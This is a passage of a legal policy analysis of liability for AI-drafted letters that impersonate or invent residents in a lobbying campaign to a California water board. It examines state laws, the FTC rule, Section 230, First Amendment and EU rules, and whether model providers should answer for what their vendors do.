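When Senator Roger Niello asked in March how the bill would have stopped the Southern California campaign, Cabaldon replied that there was "nothing to enforce". The Assembly committee proposed a prohibition in June, and it is now Section 8319 of the state's Government Code. From January, nobody may "knowingly use artificial intelligence to falsely represent that a natural person" appeared before an agency, submitted information to it or otherwise engaged with it.

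This covers the name-list letter and probably the invented-person letter, since both are falsely presented to the board as letters from a human being. A vendor that knows the names are false is clearly at risk. An association that ordered the forgery might also be at risk, if a court accepts that it "used" AI through the vendor. A provider that knows nothing about the names shouldn't be at risk.

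Section 8319 sets no fine and names no enforcer. Prosecutors could try to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets them seek up to $2,500 for each violation when a business breaks another law. If a court counted every car-wash letter as a separate violation, the maximum would be $25 million, though the judge could choose a far smaller amount. Residents would find that law harder to use, because private plaintiffs must have lost money or property. No court has had the chance to test this approach yet.

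Section 8319 also applies only to people who use AI. A vendor that puts stolen names under a paragraph typed by an employee doesn't violate it. If CiviClick is right that it didn't use AI in Southern California, Section 8319 wouldn't have covered those emails even if every name had been forged. A ban on submitting comments in people's names without their consent, regardless of how the comments were written, would be simpler to apply and would fit the harm better.

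### Older state laws and the FTC's rule

Since 2019, California law has prohibited using a bot to deceive someone online about its artificial identity, but only when the aim is to encourage a sale or "to influence a vote in an election". The water board's vote isn't an election, but the law might apply if the car-wash rule went to a public ballot and a bot wrote to residents about it.

The state's online impersonation offence is more relevant. According to a summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it applies to anyone who "knowingly and without consent credibly impersonates another actual person" online in order to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud someone. The name-list letter seems to meet every requirement except that purpose. A prosecutor could argue that the vendor meant to defraud the board, but the vendor would reply that it wanted a vote, not money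 or property. The invented-person letter falls outside the offence because it doesn't impersonate an actual person.

The older offence of false personation may avoid the argument about purpose, because it covers some acts that could benefit the impersonator. Nobody appears to have used either offence against an advocacy vendor, though the groups that complained about the Southern California campaign asked prosecutors to consider identity fraud.

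A resident might also sue under the state's law on the unauthorised use of names and signatures. CalMatters' *SB 1111* (2026), a summary of a law on digital replicas signed on the same day as SB 1159, notes that existing law allows such suits only when the use is for "specified purposes". Those purposes are mainly selling and advertising products. She would have a stronger case if the car-wash association printed her supposed endorsement in an advertisement than if it sent the same words to the water board.

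Under another state law, AB 316, companies that developed, modified or used an AI system have been unable since January 2026 to defend themselves in a civil case by claiming that the system caused the harm autonomously. If a resident sued over the made-up van on Mill Road, neither the vendor nor the provider could use the defense that the model acted on its own. They could still argue that they hadn't caused the harm or couldn't have foreseen it. AB 316 doesn't give the resident a new right to sue, so she would need another legal claim.

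Since 2024, the FTC's impersonation rule has prohibited falsely posing as a business or a government body in commerce. It might apply to a letter falsely signed by a local garage, but not to one signed with a private resident's name. In the same year, the FTC proposed extending the rule to individuals and considered covering suppliers that knew or had reason to know their products would be used for impersonation. It doesn't appear to have adopted the extension. Even if it did, a vendor could argue that a letter to a water board isn't commerce, although the vendor's sale of the service is.

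### Section 230 and the model's words

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It usually protects a website from lawsuits over what its users post. It doesn't protect anyone who is responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information. No court appears to have settled how that limit applies to text written by an AI model.

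Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, who wrote Section 230 while in Congress, have said that it doesn't cover generative AI. The simplest argument for their view is that the model composes the words. A provider could reply that the vendor supplied the instructions and the facts, and the model only arranged them. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, asks whether a service materially contributed to what made the content unlawful.

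Under that test, Section 230 protection could depend on which part of the letter is false. If the vendor supplied a stolen name, the provider can argue that it contributed nothing to the impersonation, and it might be protected from a claim about the signature. Its argument is much weaker for details the model made up, such as the van and the eleven years of visits to Mill Road, because its own system created them.

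If Section 230 does apply, even repeated complaints may not make a provider liable. At a June hearing transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), the lawyer Kel O'Hara described a man whose former boyfriend impersonated him on the dating app Grindr and sent more than a thousand strangers to his home. The man contacted Grindr over 100 times, but the courts dismissed his case under Section 230. O'Hara was supporting a resolution that urged Congress to reform the law. Grindr had only hosted a profile that someone else wrote, so a model provider couldn't be sure of the same protection.

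### The right to petition and to stay anonymous

The First Amendment protects people's right to petition the government, even when a trade association pays for the software they use to do it. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railroads had hired a publicist to turn the public and officials against the trucking industry, and much of the material appeared to come from independent groups. The Supreme Court ruled that antitrust law didn't apply to an effort to influence legislation, even a deceptive one, but it did not establish a right to sign other people's names.

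Governments have more freedom to require disclosure. In *United States v. Harriss* (1954), the Supreme Court upheld a federal law that required lobbyists to reveal who paid them, including those who pressured Congress through an "artificially stimulated letter campaign". A state could probably require the car-wash association to identify itself as the sponsor, but it would have more trouble forcing each resident to give their name. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets, partly because people may reasonably fear retaliation for their views.

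A state law against forged letters is easier to defend than one against AI-written letters, since most forgers can't claim to be exercising the named person's right to petition. SB 1159 mostly follows that distinction. Its limit on "ordinary participation" could cause trouble if an agency used it against a single resident who wrote every day with AI's help.

These limits apply to governments, not to private companies. OpenAI can ban lobbying with its models even though California almost certainly couldn't ban lobbying with AI.

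### The European rule on political advertising

The European Union's regulation on political advertising, most of which has applied since October 2025, covers paid messages that are "liable and designed to influence" a legislative or regulatory process at any level, including local. If the car-wash dispute took place in an EU town, an advertisement urging residents to oppose the rule would probably count. It would need a label naming the association as sponsor and information about how much the association had paid.

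Companies that sell political advertising services must ask customers to declare whether the work is political, and must keep records. A vendor that recruits and prepares messages for a client would probably have these duties. A model provider might claim the regulation's exemption for purely ancillary services, although calling writing the message ancillary would be awkward.

It is less clear whether the letters themselves are advertising. The association pays for them and intends them to influence a rule, but the regulation exempts opinions people express in a personal capacity. An edited letter has a good claim to that exemption, but a name-list letter doesn't, because it isn't the named person's opinion.

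The regulation is mainly about who is paying, so a forged letter with an accurate sponsor label could comply with its labelling rules. The General Data Protection Regulation would protect the European resident better. It restricts the use of her name and address without a lawful basis, gives extra protection to information about political opinions, and lets her seek compensation directly from the vendor without having to show that anyone had used AI.

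### The car-wash campaign in California

The table applies to a campaign that takes place after Section 8319 comes into force and whose vendor uses Claude under Anthropic's standard terms. "Clear" means the wording of the contract or law gives a fairly definite answer. "Untested" means the answer depends on a question no court appears to have decided. "Varies" means the answer depends on the client's contract with the vendor, which they can write as they like.

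| Letter | Company | Under contract | Under law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | Provider | Clear: owes the resident nothing | Clear: no false attribution |
| Edited | Vendor | Untested: may face suspension if it hides the sponsor | Clear: residents may use AI for their own letters |
| Edited | Client | Varies: little to dispute | Varies: local lobbying laws may require disclosure |
| Tick-box | Provider | Clear: the vendor covers claims about its inputs | Untested: liability for facts the model invented |
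| Tick-box | Vendor | Untested: whether unread letters break the usage policy | Untested: whether the resident "submitted" text she never saw |
| Tick-box | Client | Varies: may owe the vendor if it supplied a false detail | Untested: liability for a detail it didn't request |
| Name-list | Provider | Clear: the vendor covers claims, except for the provider's own wrongdoing | Untested: liability after it ignores warnings |
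| Name-list | Vendor | Clear: suspension and an uncapped indemnity | Clear that Section 8319 prohibits it if the vendor knew; penalty untested |
| Name-list | Client | Varies: may owe the vendor if it supplied the list, or have a claim if the vendor promised consent | Untested: whether ordering the letters counts as using AI |
| Invented-person | Provider | Clear: the same indemnity | Untested: liability after it ignores warnings, though there is no impersonated resident to sue |
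| Invented-person | Vendor | Clear: suspension and an uncapped indemnity | Section 8319 probably prohibits it; penalty untested |
| Invented-person | Client | Varies: may have a claim for supporters it paid for and didn't get | Untested: the same question about using AI |

If the vendor used an OpenAI model, the main difference would be in its contract. OpenAI's ban on lobbying might allow the company to suspend the vendor over edited letters even if the association was open about its role.

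The client's position would also depend on what it knew, as it did in the net neutrality case.

### Whether providers should answer for vendors

Making providers liable would give them a reason to check on vendors. At present, Anthropic would earn about $41 from the car-wash letters and could pass most of the legal risk to the vendor. It also loses nothing if it never uses its right to request information. If it had to compensate residents itself, it might ask for consent records or require vendors to carry insurance. Residents would also have someone to sue if a small vendor went out of business.

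The provider could still recover its losses from the vendor through the indemnity. The main effect of liability would be that the provider, rather than the resident, bears the risk that the vendor can't pay. That seems fairer, because the provider chose to do business with the vendor and the resident didn't.

But the provider usually can't see whether residents consented, so it might refuse all advocacy work. Suppose one letter in every 10,000 led to a $1,000 payment that the provider couldn't recover. Its expected cost would be about 24 times its revenue from the letters. It could cover that by charging an extra 10 cents per letter, which is little compared with the $2.50 a vendor might charge to recruit each supporter. However, honest vendors would then be paying for the forgers, and a cautious provider might rather give up the $41 it earns from 10,000 letters than work out the right price.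 Tenants' groups would then lose a useful tool because a few vendors forged letters.

Making model providers liable would also push forgers towards downloaded models or letters written without AI. The vendor and the client are usually better targets, because they know where the names came from and can stop the forgery whatever software they use.

A narrower duty would avoid much of this. It could require a provider that received credible evidence of letters disowned by their named senders to preserve its records, ask the vendor for proof of consent, and suspend the vendor if it refused. The provider would be liable only if it ignored the evidence. This resembles the knowledge test that the FTC kept when it cancelled its order against Rytr. Anthropic's contract already gives the company the powers it would need.

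Requiring signed statements from several of the people named on the letters would discourage false complaints, and the vendor could have a few days to respond before a suspension. The duty would do little for a resident whose name was on the first forged letter discovered, but she could still pursue claims against the vendor and the client.
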